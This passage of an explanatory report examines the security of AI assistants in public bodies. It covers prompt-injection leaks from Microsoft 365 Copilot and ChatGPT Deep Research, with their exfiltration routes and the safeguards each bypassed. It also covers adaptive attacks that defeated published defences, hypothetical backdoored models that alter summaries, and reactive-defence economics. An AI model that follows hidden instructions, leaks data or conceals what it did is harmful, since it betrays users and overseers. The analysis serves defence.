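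Services Australia began repairing the portal while it was still investigating, and the minister for government services asked for the portal's data to be moved to data.gov.au, a newer and better-protected site. On 27 October, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, named "the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing" as a new threat in its annual report, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*.

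On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) describes two of the recommendations, which were to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time and to explore legal protection for companies that promptly report incidents and near misses. A reporting deadline would have shortened the 29 days that OpenAI spent validating what it knew, but not the 54 days before that, when it hadn't yet noticed the incident. Independent checks of models and the planned duty to maintain security controls during a model's development are more relevant to that first delay.

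The review also recommended considering a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. It is unclear whether OpenAI broke existing law. HeadTopics reported that it had not, but Marles had said in September that the incident raised questions about this, and Albanese avoided a direct answer in November. The Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government published the recommendations but not the full review, and Albanese suggested it withheld the rest for national security reasons. The government expected to give more details of its AI standards by the end of the year and to bring legislation to parliament in 2027.

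## Instructions hidden in documents: office assistants repaired one attack at a time

Anyone can email a public office, and an AI assistant that reads the office's mail may follow instructions hidden in a message. Since 2024, security researchers have repeatedly used this weakness to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's emails, files and calendar. Microsoft fixed the flaws they reported, but researchers kept finding others.

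### Why a model can mistake a letter for an order

Databases have long had a similar problem called SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. Suppose the invented benefits office has a page where caseworkers search for claimants by surname. A badly written program inserts the typed text directly into an SQL command and sends that command to the database. If an intruder types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname, the database runs it and may return every record.

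Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a gap in it and sends the surname separately, so the database treats anything in the gap as a name to look up, even if it is valid SQL.

A language model receives the office's standing instructions, the caseworker's request and the claimant's letters as one sequence of tokens, and it calculates the next token from the whole sequence. Suppliers train models to follow instructions, but nothing in the calculation reliably marks a sentence in a letter as material to summarise rather than an instruction to carry out.

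David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which gives only his initial, makes this his central point in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the centre in December 2025: language models do not distinguish data from instructions. His example is a recruitment system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview, and the model may do so. Developers can label the CV as data or train the model to give their own instructions priority, but both methods try to add the missing distinction. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

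He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its special permissions. Programmers can fix that fault in ordinary software, but he argues that with a language model they can only make the trick less likely to work and limit the damage when it does.

The office also cannot check everything before the system goes live. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats the documents that an agent retrieves as part of its supply chain, like software libraries. The office can inspect a library before installing it, but new letters will keep arriving after the system is in use.

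Some assistants also keep a memory between sessions, so an injected entry can influence later, unrelated work. Yang and colleagues cite one method, MINJA, in which attackers planted malicious records in an agent's memory just by sending it queries. They put the attack's average success rate at about 77%.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could use the flaw, which Aim Labs named EchoLeak, to steal internal data by sending one email.

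The email looks like ordinary business, and the attack works even if the employee who receives it never opens it. When she later asks Copilot a question about her work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. The email's instructions lead it to put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. Her browser loads images automatically, so it requests that address and sends the details to the attacker. The instructions also tell Copilot not to mention the email, so at most she sees a broken image.

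Several safeguards should have prevented this, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how each failed. A classifier that looks for injected instructions missed them because they read like a request to a human colleague. A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers recognised one way of writing a link but not another. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch pages from other sites, and this service passed the data on.

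Like every detector of its kind, the classifier could only estimate whether a text was malicious. The link filter and the list of approved sites were fixed rules, each with an exception the attacker could use. None of the three addressed the underlying problem, which was that Copilot read strangers' emails while it had the employee's access to internal files.

Microsoft finished repairing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. It rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

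Reddy and Gujral describe two changes secondhand. Copilot began stripping outside content of the kinds of links and images used in the attack, and customers reportedly gained options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain contexts. The second change is more fundamental, but it makes Copilot less useful because outside messages often contain relevant information. Later attacks show that Copilot continued to read outsiders' emails alongside internal documents.

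Microsoft (2025) explained its general approach in July, without naming EchoLeak. It called prompt injection an inherent risk of current language models and said it tries to prevent harm even when an injection succeeds, rather than relying on blocking every attempt. It does this partly by blocking known ways for data to leave. It also said that when someone reports a flaw, it looks for variants and tries to protect against the whole class. The flaws that researchers found later give some idea of how well this has worked.

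### The flaws before and after EchoLeak

| Flaw | Assistant | Repaired | How the data got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, found February 2024 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | July 2024 | A link that the user had to click |
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | May 2025 | An image address, relayed by a Teams service |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT Deep Research | August 2025 | A web page that the agent visited |
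| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | By mid-June 2026 | An image address, relayed by Bing |
| ReLeak, first route | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 15 November 2026 | An image address, relayed by Bing |
| ReLeak, second route | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 11 November 2026 | Links in documents that Copilot created |
| ReLeak, third route | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 17 September 2026 | Code that Copilot ran |

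EchoLeak was a variant of an older attack. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the flaw of February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. After that flaw was repaired, EchoLeak got data out without a click. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, wrote that a dozen products had already suffered similar leaks. He attributes them to three things in combination: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three stops the theft. When Amazon's office assistant, Amazon Q for Business, was found to leak data through links, Amazon stopped displaying links altogether, which closed every leak of this type through a clickable link.

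The ShadowLeak flaw affected ChatGPT's research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. A crafted email contained instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages, put their contents into a web address and visit that address. The visit came from OpenAI's servers, so it might leave no trace in the user's browser or in an employer's monitoring of staff computers, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out. OpenAI fixed the flaw, and there is no evidence of a campaign against real users, but an office that relied on its own logs could not have ruled out a theft.

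SearchLeak, the next flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, did require a click. Varonis, the security company that found it, reports in *SearchLeak* (2026) that the victim followed a link to a genuine Microsoft address, which contained instructions for Copilot. Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and put the result into an image address. Microsoft's safeguard for making such images harmless took effect only after Copilot had finished its answer, and by then the browser had already loaded the image. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was on the list of approved sites and relayed the data, as the Teams service had done a year earlier.

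Varonis had already seen the same first step work in Reprompt, a flaw it found in the consumer version of Copilot, and was surprised that it also worked in the business version. Two months after SearchLeak, Varonis described another consumer flaw, CoSnitch, which combined malicious web addresses with false entries in Copilot's memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Microsoft patched CoSnitch too.

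In December 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more attack routes under the name ReLeak. All three began with an email and needed no click. Microsoft's injection detector stopped none of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

The first route is the clearest evidence that Microsoft's repairs were narrow. It sent data out in an image address that Bing fetched. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* dates the team's reports to between 29 July and 20 August, at least six weeks after Varonis announced that Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak. The details of the two attacks may differ, but the SearchLeak repair evidently did not stop Bing from relaying stolen data. A repair of the whole class would have covered every approved service that fetches addresses on request. Varonis had advised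 organisations in June to check their lists of approved services for any that do this.

The other two ReLeak routes used Copilot's abilities beyond answering questions. It could create a document containing a link that Microsoft's background systems would later visit, even after the conversation had ended. It could also run code in an isolated environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, blocked outgoing traffic, but the researchers found ways round the block. Each new ability had given Copilot another way to send data out, so blocking the old routes was not enough.

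The researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. They work for a company that sells security products, and nobody publishes a count of the attacks that Microsoft's safeguards stop. Neither they nor Microsoft knew of any customer who had lost data through these flaws. Microsoft can repair every customer's assistant at once, which is an advantage over software that each office has to update. Still, the last patch came 109 days after the first ReLeak report, and the repair depended on the flaws being reported, which a criminal who found them would not have done.

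HM Revenue & Customs and the Department for Work and Pensions have introduced Copilot, and GenAI.mil offers ChatGPT to US military staff. The researchers report no tests or thefts involving government installations, and an agency's version may lack the affected features. But a department using an unpatched version could have done little about a flaw it did not know about in software running on Microsoft's servers.

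### Published defences against attackers who adapt

A large test in October 2025 gives reason to doubt that building better detectors will be enough. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences. Ten were meant mainly to stop prompt injection, and the other two to stop users from getting harmful content out of a model.

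Developers usually test a defence against a fixed collection of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead let the attacker adapt to the defence. A program generated an attack, measured how well it worked, and revised it over many rounds. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

Most of the 12 failed more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported success rates for attackers of close to zero. The failures covered four types of defence:

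- **Instructions to the model.** Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time on a standard test of agents. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.
- **Training.** The makers of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, reported a 2% success rate for attackers on the same test. The new rate was 96%.
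- **Filters.** Adaptive attacks got past three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.
- **Hidden checks.** MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request, to see whether outside text is driving its actions. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time when they knew.

People did even better than the automated search. On a selection of the tests, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human participant found a working attack for every test.

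Microsoft invented spotlighting and listed it among its protections three months before this study appeared. The company had described it as a way to lower the odds of an attack, not a guarantee against one. Nasr and colleagues did not test Copilot or its full set of safeguards.

They also gave their attackers generous conditions. The programs had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked a filter they could see how confident it was that the text was malicious. Someone who posts one letter to a benefits office learns much less from a failure. David C suggests that offices take advantage of this by logging failed actions, since an attacker will probably need several attempts. But if the office uses a commercial assistant, an attacker can buy the same product and practise on his own account, where the office will see nothing. (This is an inference, though the Cato team did use AI agents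 to generate and test its malicious prompts.)

Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of protection, because they stop careless attackers with little effort. But the study's results cast doubt on using a filter's score against last year's attacks to measure safety against next year's. A supplier that adds each newly reported attack to its filter will see its score improve even if a determined attacker gets in as easily as before. Microsoft says that its protections for Copilot "continue to evolve as new techniques are identified", which is sensible maintenance but lets attackers use a new technique before the protections are updated.

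### Limiting what a deceived assistant can do

The alternative is to assume that some injections will succeed and to restrict what they can do. Microsoft now advises its customers to do this, and David C considers it the most important part of designing such a system. He recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's level. A model reading an email from a stranger could then see and do only what the stranger could.

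In the benefits office, this could mean splitting the work between two models. The first processes the claimant's letters and bank statements. It has no tools, so it cannot open other files or web pages, and it can only fill in a form with fixed fields such as monthly income, rent and the date of a job loss. The second model takes requests from the caseworker and can search the claims database and prepare letters, but it never receives the claimant's documents. Ordinary software passes the completed form to the second model and rejects any entry that isn't a number, a date or an item from a list. If a letter contains a hidden order to email the contents of the database, the first model may treat it as a genuine instruction but cannot carry it out, and the order never reaches the second model.

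A related method, information-flow control, labels data. The software marks a claimant's letter as untrusted and the database as confidential, and these labels follow the data through every step. A fixed rule then blocks certain combinations, such as sending anything confidential to an outside address after the model has read something untrusted. The rule is ordinary code, so the model can't override it. Microsoft has developed a version called FIDES. David C also points to a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the university ETH Zurich, which he describes as one of the first major publications on preventing injection through design.

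A rule of this kind would have stopped EchoLeak however cleverly the attacker had worded the email. It would also have covered all three ReLeak routes if Microsoft had enforced it everywhere data could leave the system. That is hard to do. Copilot's code environment already had a fixed rule against outgoing traffic, which failed because of a flaw in its implementation. But engineers can find and fix such a flaw as they would in any other program, whereas nobody can list every way to word a deceptive message.

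The case for these designs rests more on reasoning than on published results from offices. Microsoft presents FIDES as research and gives no figures for how many attacks it stops or how much useful work it prevents. David C gives no such figures for the designs he recommends. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions, such as those on an assistant's memory. The survey therefore offers buyers no standard test for comparing how well products resist these attacks. Chu also argues that a safeguard in one part of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another, so an office that separates reading from acting would still have to protect the memory and the tools.

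How much restrictions reduce a model's usefulness depends on its job. Summarising one claim requires only that claimant's documents, so the benefits office could cut the model off from everything else and lose very little. An assistant like Copilot is harder to restrict because people buy it to combine information from many places. If an employee asks it to compare a supplier's email with last year's confidential bids, the request combines untrusted and confidential text, and a strict rule would block some of what she might want done with the answer.

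Offices can make exceptions by asking a person to approve them. Copilot in Outlook, for example, can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Microsoft acknowledges that such steps make a product less pleasant to use. These steps protect the office only if staff read what they approve, and a caseworker with hundreds of drafts may stop reading them.

A more serious limitation for public bodies is that these measures, like a monitor of tool calls, cannot catch a false summary, because it involves no theft or forbidden action. A claimant could hide a line in a medical letter telling the model to record her savings as zero. The model that reads the letter would enter a zero in the correct field, the software would accept it because it is a number, and the second model would work from it. Suppliers may also give such cases less attention. Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only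 if it affects security, and its main examples are leaked data and unintended actions.

The office can check some fields against other records. For example, ordinary software can compare the savings figure with data from the claimant's bank. But the office has no comparable check for a free-text summary of how an illness affects someone's ability to work. David C advises that if a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains after all precautions, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

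## Why defenders wait for the breach: the case of British payment cards

Between 2003 and 2006, British banks introduced payment cards with a chip and began asking customers in shops for a PIN instead of a signature. Fraud in British shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made online or by phone rose, because criminals had moved to routes that the banks had not yet closed. Similarly, researchers kept finding new ways to get data out of Copilot after each of Microsoft's repairs. Waiting to see which route attackers take next before spending on security can be sensible, but only if the defender notices the attacks. A defender who doesn't pay for the damage also has little reason to spend enough. A public body with a compromised AI model may not notice the attacks, and it may not pay for the damage they cause.

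### Where the fraud went

A chip is much harder to forge than the magnetic strip on older cards, and someone who steals a card usually doesn't know its PIN. Losses at UK retailers fell by 67% between 2004 and 2009, according to Electronic Payments International.

However, the new cards still carried a magnetic strip, and cash machines in countries without the new system accepted it. *EMV*, an article in *Communications of the ACM* named after the chip standard, describes how criminals exploited this by tampering with shop terminals to record card details and PINs, then making fake magnetic-strip cards from the recordings. This would not have worked before the repair, because customers had signed in shops and typed their PINs only at cash machines. Counterfeit fraud rose after the change and took five years to fall back to its earlier level.

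The chip did almost nothing to protect remote purchases, where the buyer only types or reads out the card's details. In 2007, fraud on these purchases rose by 37% to £290.5 million, more than half of all card fraud losses, according to Finextra's *Card fraud abroad pushes UK losses up 25%*. Fraud committed abroad with stolen UK card details rose by 77% to £207.6 million.

Böhme and Moore (2010) note that the banks correctly expected fewer losses from lost and stolen cards within the UK. The banks did not foresee how quickly criminals would change tactics, and remote fraud rose much higher than they had forecast. Many banks then began to issue card readers that checked the PIN for online transactions too.

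None of this makes the new cards a failure. Card fraud losses reached £609.9 million in 2008, but that was 0.12% of card spending, down from 0.14% in 2004, according to The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* (2009). Card fraud losses fell to £440.3 million in 2009.

### The iterated weakest link

Böhme and Moore use the cards to illustrate a game called the iterated weakest link. A defender owns something valuable, and an attacker has n possible routes to it, called threats. The defender can close any route by buying the matching defence. He knows the price of each defence but is less sure how much each route costs the attacker, so he ranks the routes from cheapest to most expensive by their expected cost. The symbol σ stands for the size of his uncertainty. If σ is zero, the ranking is right. As σ grows, a route he thought expensive is more likely to be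 cheap.

The attacker knows the true cost of each route. In each round, he attacks through the cheapest route still open, but only if the attack is profitable.

In the static version of the game, the defender chooses his defences once, before the first attack. In the dynamic version, he can buy more each round after seeing which route the attacker used.

Böhme and Moore's example has 25 routes of attack. The asset is worth $1 million and earns 5%, or $50,000. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The attacker's expected cost is $15,000 for the cheapest route and rises by $1,000 with each route after that. These numbers are illustrative and were not measured at any bank.

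| The defender's best choice and its results | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 4 | σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Static:** defences bought | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 31.2% | none | none |
| **Dynamic:** defences bought at the start | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 18.9% |

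A reader can reproduce the static figures by assuming that the attacker gains the $25,000 the defender loses and that one unit of σ is $1,000. The dollar calculations below use the same assumptions.

When there is no uncertainty, eleven routes cost the attacker $25,000 or less. The twelfth costs $26,000, more than he would gain, so closing eleven routes ends the attacks. Closing only nine would achieve nothing, because he would use the tenth. The return of 51.5% implies that the eleven defences cost about $16,500 and save $25,000.

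At σ = 1, the static defender buys a twelfth defence as insurance. The twelfth route is expected to cost the attacker $26,000, but there is now about a 16% chance that it actually costs less than $25,000. Closing it adds about $2,100 to the defender's spending and reduces his expected losses by almost $4,000. A thirteenth defence could save at most another $600, so he stops at twelve.

At σ = 4, the static defender buys no defences. If he bought the same eleven as before, fourteen routes would remain open, with about a 79% chance that at least one was profitable to attack. He would pay $16,500 to avoid roughly $5,000 in expected losses. Buying more would not reduce his losses enough to justify the price. He keeps more money by accepting an attack in every round, which takes half of the $50,000.

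Now suppose that the defender can also buy defences later. At σ = 1, he starts with nine defences instead of twelve and can wait to find out whether the next few routes are profitable for the attacker. If an attack comes, he loses $25,000 and closes that route for all later rounds. If none comes, he saves the price of a defence he did not need. Attacks rise from 2.4% to 6.1% of rounds, but his return on security spending rises from 31.2% to 52.8%. This is slightly above the return with perfect knowledge, probably because some routes turn out to be unexpectedly expensive for the attacker and never need closing.

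At σ = 4, the option to wait instead increases the number of defences bought before the first attack, from none to seven. In the static game, seven defences are almost worthless because the attacker will probably find a cheap one among the eighteen undefended routes. In the dynamic game, the defender can close those routes as the attacker reveals them, so the first seven defences are worth buying. At σ = 8, the ranking is so unreliable that the defender buys only three defences before the first attack.

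Böhme and Moore conclude that some of the breaches in the news are unavoidable side effects of a sensible strategy, so a breach does not always prove negligence. This also explains why a defender might leave a known weakness open even when a defence exists. But their reasoning does not always favour waiting. They found that at moderate levels of uncertainty, a defender in the dynamic game should buy more defences at the start if they require a large investment that he can't recover.

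The game also begins with a finished system, so the defender can close attack routes but cannot build a system that has fewer to begin with. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) criticises security economics for continuing to focus on reacting after development, and extends Böhme and Moore's game to include spending on secure software engineering. The supplier of an AI model decides most of that earlier spending, and the invented benefits office can influence it only as a customer.

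### Reactive defence as learning

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) makes a more general case for reactive defence. After each attack, the paper's reactive defender moves some of his budget towards the route that the attacker used. Over many attacks, he does nearly as well as the best fixed proactive defence, even if the attacker knows his strategy. That fixed defence is the single division of the budget that would have worked best against the whole series of attacks. Gradual adjustment matters because a defender who spends everything on stopping the last attack can leave himself open to the next.

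This result assumes that no single attack is catastrophic. A defender ruined by the first attack can't benefit from a strategy that does well on average. One bad decision is rarely a catastrophe for a benefits office, but it may be one for a claimant who loses her home because her payments stop.

The result also assumes that the defender can move the budget freely between defences, which public bodies often can't do. For example, if the benefits office discovers that its AI summaries are unreliable, it can't quickly go back to reading everything in full, because it has reassigned half its caseworkers.

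### When nobody sees the attack

Böhme and Moore's defender learns from every attack because he sees which route the attacker took. A public body whose AI model quietly leaves facts out of summaries may not know that an attack has happened at all. It then learns nothing between rounds, and the option to invest later is worth nothing. In effect, it is back in the static game. (This is an inference from the structure of the game. Böhme and Moore do not discuss hidden attacks.)

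An office that expects to see attacks but doesn't can be worse off than one that knows it has only one chance to choose its defences. When σ = 1, the dynamic defender starts with nine defences. If he sees each attack and responds, attacks occur in 6.1% of rounds. If he never sees them, he never buys the remaining defences, and there is about a 93% chance that at least one open route is profitable. The attacker can then use that route in every round. The twelve defences of the static game would have reduced the risk to 2.4%.

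In the static game, the defender's best choice at higher levels of uncertainty is to buy no defences. But the game doesn't include the option of withdrawing the asset. A public body can do that by not using the AI model for a task, and this may be better than any defence it could buy if hidden attacks are likely and the harm is serious.

Real attackers seek out places where defenders can't see them. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on investigations by its security company Mandiant, describes espionage groups that target routers and remote-access devices because these typically lack standard detection software. According to Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), the median time that intruders spent inside a system rose from 11 to 14 days, and espionage cases could last up to four months, though these figures cover only intrusions that someone eventually found.

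But the office doesn't have to wait for a visible breach. It can pay people to attack its system, or learn about flaws from outside researchers, as Microsoft did with Copilot. It can also reread random bundles, which could reveal wrong summaries even if the model's backdoor is undetectable.

Rereading random claims is a slow way to detect an attacker who alters only a few summaries. Suppose a compromised model alters one summary in a thousand, which is two of the office's 2,000 claims a week. A caseworker who rereads 50 random bundles a week has about a 5% chance each week of picking one with an altered summary, so she would take about 20 weeks on average to reach the first. She would then have to recognise it as a possible attack rather than an ordinary mistake.

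### When someone else pays

Böhme and Moore calculate what is best for the defender, and they warn that this leaves out the costs of insecurity to everyone else. In their example with no uncertainty, the defender pays $16,500 for eleven defences and avoids a loss of $25,000. Suppose an attack still does $25,000 of damage, but the defender bears only $15,000 of it and his customers bear the rest. He now saves money by letting the attacks continue. Buying half the defences would not help, because the attacker would use one of the open routes. With these figures, a defender who bears less than about two-thirds of the damage is better off buying no defences.

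The British banks moved some of their losses to shops and cardholders. *EMV* describes a "liability shift", in which banks changed their terms so that shops paid for disputed transactions made without a PIN. If a thief had used the PIN, the bank could blame the cardholder for carelessness or complicity. Soon after the launch, Anderson, Bond and Murdoch wrote in *Chip and Spin* that customers had the most to lose from the change.

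Customers also found it harder to prove their case. An expert can usually identify a forged signature, but a customer can hardly prove that she never told anyone her PIN. *EMV* describes a man whose card was stolen while he was on holiday in Turkey. His bank refused to refund him because the shop had reported that the buyer used a PIN. He managed to get a copy of the receipt, which showed that the thief had signed.

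Murdoch and Anderson argue in *Security Protocols and Evidence* that as long as banks pay for their own decisions about risk, there is reason to hope they will make good ones. A bank that can pass on its losses has less reason to prevent fraud or to keep records that might prove a customer right.

The same problem applies to public bodies. If a compromised model wrongly flags a claim, the claimant loses her income before the office loses anything, and the office may even spend less that month. Appeals, repayments and political embarrassment can harm the office later, but only if someone discovers the error, and the claimant may have no access to the model's version, settings or output. The level of protection that is best for the office is therefore likely to be too low for the public, even if the office calculates it perfectly. This also makes the first problem worse, because an office that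 doesn't bear the loss has one less way of noticing the attack.

### A compulsory minimum

One response is to stop leaving the decision to each defender. Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025), in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, simulated 5,000 organisations facing 50 ransomware groups, criminals who lock an organisation's data and demand payment. They based many of the starting values on real data, including average annual security spending of 1% of an organisation's resources.

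In each round, every organisation could invest in security, buy insurance or do nothing, and it chose whichever had the lowest expected cost to itself. Most did nothing. Ransom payments made the attackers richer, so they could afford to attack better-protected targets, and in all 100 runs the defenders eventually lost everything.

Hastings and Sethumadhavan then required every organisation to spend at least 1% of its resources on security in each round. The defenders still lost everything, but most of their wealth now went on security instead of ransoms. Attackers survived for about 700 rounds by attacking small, weak targets, while the stronger organisations ran down their wealth paying for security.

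With a 2% minimum, the average organisation could stop more than 70% of attacks within about ten rounds, before the attackers had collected enough ransom money to pay for expensive attacks. The attacks soon stopped, and organisations spent less on security in total than under the 1% rule. Minimums above 2% also stopped the attacks but wasted money. Compulsory insurance made little difference.

The exact threshold deserves little weight. In the main simulations, organisations could lose wealth but not earn any. When Hastings and Sethumadhavan let defenders' wealth grow by 1% or more per round, it grew faster than ransoms reduced it, even though security fell to zero, and they declined to draw strong conclusions from that version. They also did not model breaches that spread from one organisation to another, as happened when the compromise of Trivy spread to LiteLLM.

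The simulation result still addresses part of the problem with payment cards and public bodies. A compulsory minimum makes organisations spend money on protection that benefits others, even before anyone has seen an attack. But in the simulation it works by depriving criminals of income. Neither an intelligence service that wants to influence visa decisions nor a supplier's employee with a grudge depends on ransom payments. A spending rule also doesn't specify what to buy, so an office could meet a 2% minimum with excellent network protection without checking any AI summaries.

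### Making attacks more expensive

Gaynor argues in *The worst truism in information security* that defenders don't have to remove every weakness, because they succeed whenever an attack costs more than it is worth. Gaynor is objecting to a claim security specialists often repeat, that attackers need to find only one weakness while defenders have to be perfect. If that were true, proactive defence would look hopeless, because no large system is free of weaknesses.

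Böhme and Moore's attacker follows the same rule, and their example shows how a defender can use it. With no uncertainty, the cheapest route costs $15,000 and an attack brings in $25,000. A defender could end the attacks without closing any particular route, either by adding $11,000 to the cost of every route or by reducing the attacker's gain to less than $15,000. Either measure would be a better purchase than eleven separate defences if it cost less than their total price of $16,500.

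Gaynor gives examples of defences that make an attack harder and defences that make it less rewarding. Running a program in an isolated environment can force the attacker to find a second weakness, while scrambling stored passwords makes them less valuable to steal. Restricting an AI assistant's access to files also reduces what an attacker can gain. These proactive defences don't require the office to predict the next attack.

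Gaynor also argues that monitoring reverses the old saying, because when defenders are watching, an intruder has to avoid every mistake that might reveal him. This describes the Commission breach reasonably well, but it applies less well to a compromised model that only writes misleading summaries.

A defender can also misjudge what an attack is worth to the attacker. Gaynor warns that an organisation may carefully prepare for amateurs and then face a military intelligence service. A criminal might value a false decision by a benefits office at the amount of the payment. A foreign government that wanted to discredit the welfare system might pay far more for it. Gaynor recommends having people attempt an attack to test how hard it is, because developers tend to overestimate the difficulty.

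### How fast attackers use a published flaw

Reactive defence also depends on quick repairs. In Böhme and Moore's dynamic game, the defender loses $25,000 to an attack and closes the route before the next round. If the repair took three rounds, the loss would be $75,000. The faster attackers work, or the slower defenders repair, the stronger the case for buying protection in advance.

Recent evidence suggests attackers are often much faster. In July 2026, Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* reported that researchers at the security company Dream had seen an attacker turn a newly disclosed critical flaw into a working attack in nine hours and aim it at government customers. According to Verizon, companies took a median of 43 days to repair critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 the year before. The nine-hour case is a single example from a company that sells security, but even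 a much slower attacker would have had plenty of time before a typical repair.

According to Google Cloud, the first attack on a flaw comes an average of seven days before the repair is released. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) counted 884 flaws that attackers were first seen exploiting in 2025. For 28.96% of them, the first known attack came on or before the day the flaw was published, compared with 23.6% in 2024.

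Some headlines make the trend look clearer than it is. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that the share had dropped back to 23.43% in the first half of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* noted that the overall timing of attacks in 2025 was much the same as in 2024. But flaws are reaching the lists of known attacks sooner. The median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on VulnCheck's list fell from 120 days to 80. The security company Rapid7 found that the median time to reach a list kept by CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, fell from 8.5 days to five, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026). The two medians are far apart because the lists cover different flaws.

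When one victim discovers an attack, these lists let thousands of other defenders close the same route without suffering a breach themselves. A CISA directive now recommends repairing the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days, with evidence of attacks among the criteria. Jen Easterly, the agency's former director, has warned that defenders of widely used internet-connected products have less and less time to wait for that evidence.

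The figures all concern conventional software flaws, which a supplier can usually describe and repair once someone finds them. A similar list of compromised AI models could help public bodies in the same way, but a model could be added only after somebody noticed the compromise. Discovering a backdoor that alters a few summaries a week may take far longer than repairing it.

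## Robodebt and Horizon: how long wrong computer output lasted in public administration

Public bodies have sometimes kept acting on wrong computer output for years after people told them about it. In Australia, an automated scheme called Robodebt charged welfare recipients for debts that many of them did not owe. In the UK, the Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, reported shortfalls that did not exist, and innocent people went to prison. Both cases are evidence of how institutions respond when someone says the computer is wrong, which the victim of a compromised model would also have to say. Neither case involved an attacker or a language model.

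### How averaging produced false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients declared their earnings to the Department of Human Services (DHS), while employers reported to the tax office, often with one figure for the whole year. Robodebt compared the two. When they differed, DHS told the recipient to go online and explain why, according to the overview of a later public inquiry, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). If the recipient didn't reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, software divided that figure evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had given.

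Suppose a student earns $1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefit for the other half. (These figures and the benefit rule below are invented.) She correctly declares no earnings for her 13 fortnights on benefit, so she owes nothing. Her employer reports $16,900 for the year. The software divides this by 26 and treats the result, $650, as her earnings in each fortnight on benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150, she appears to have been overpaid $250 each fortnight, or $3,250 in all. The scheme also added a 10% penalty, which brings her bill to $3,575.

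Averaging doesn't harm someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But many benefit recipients have irregular hours, and students' working patterns follow an academic year that doesn't match the tax year, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out.

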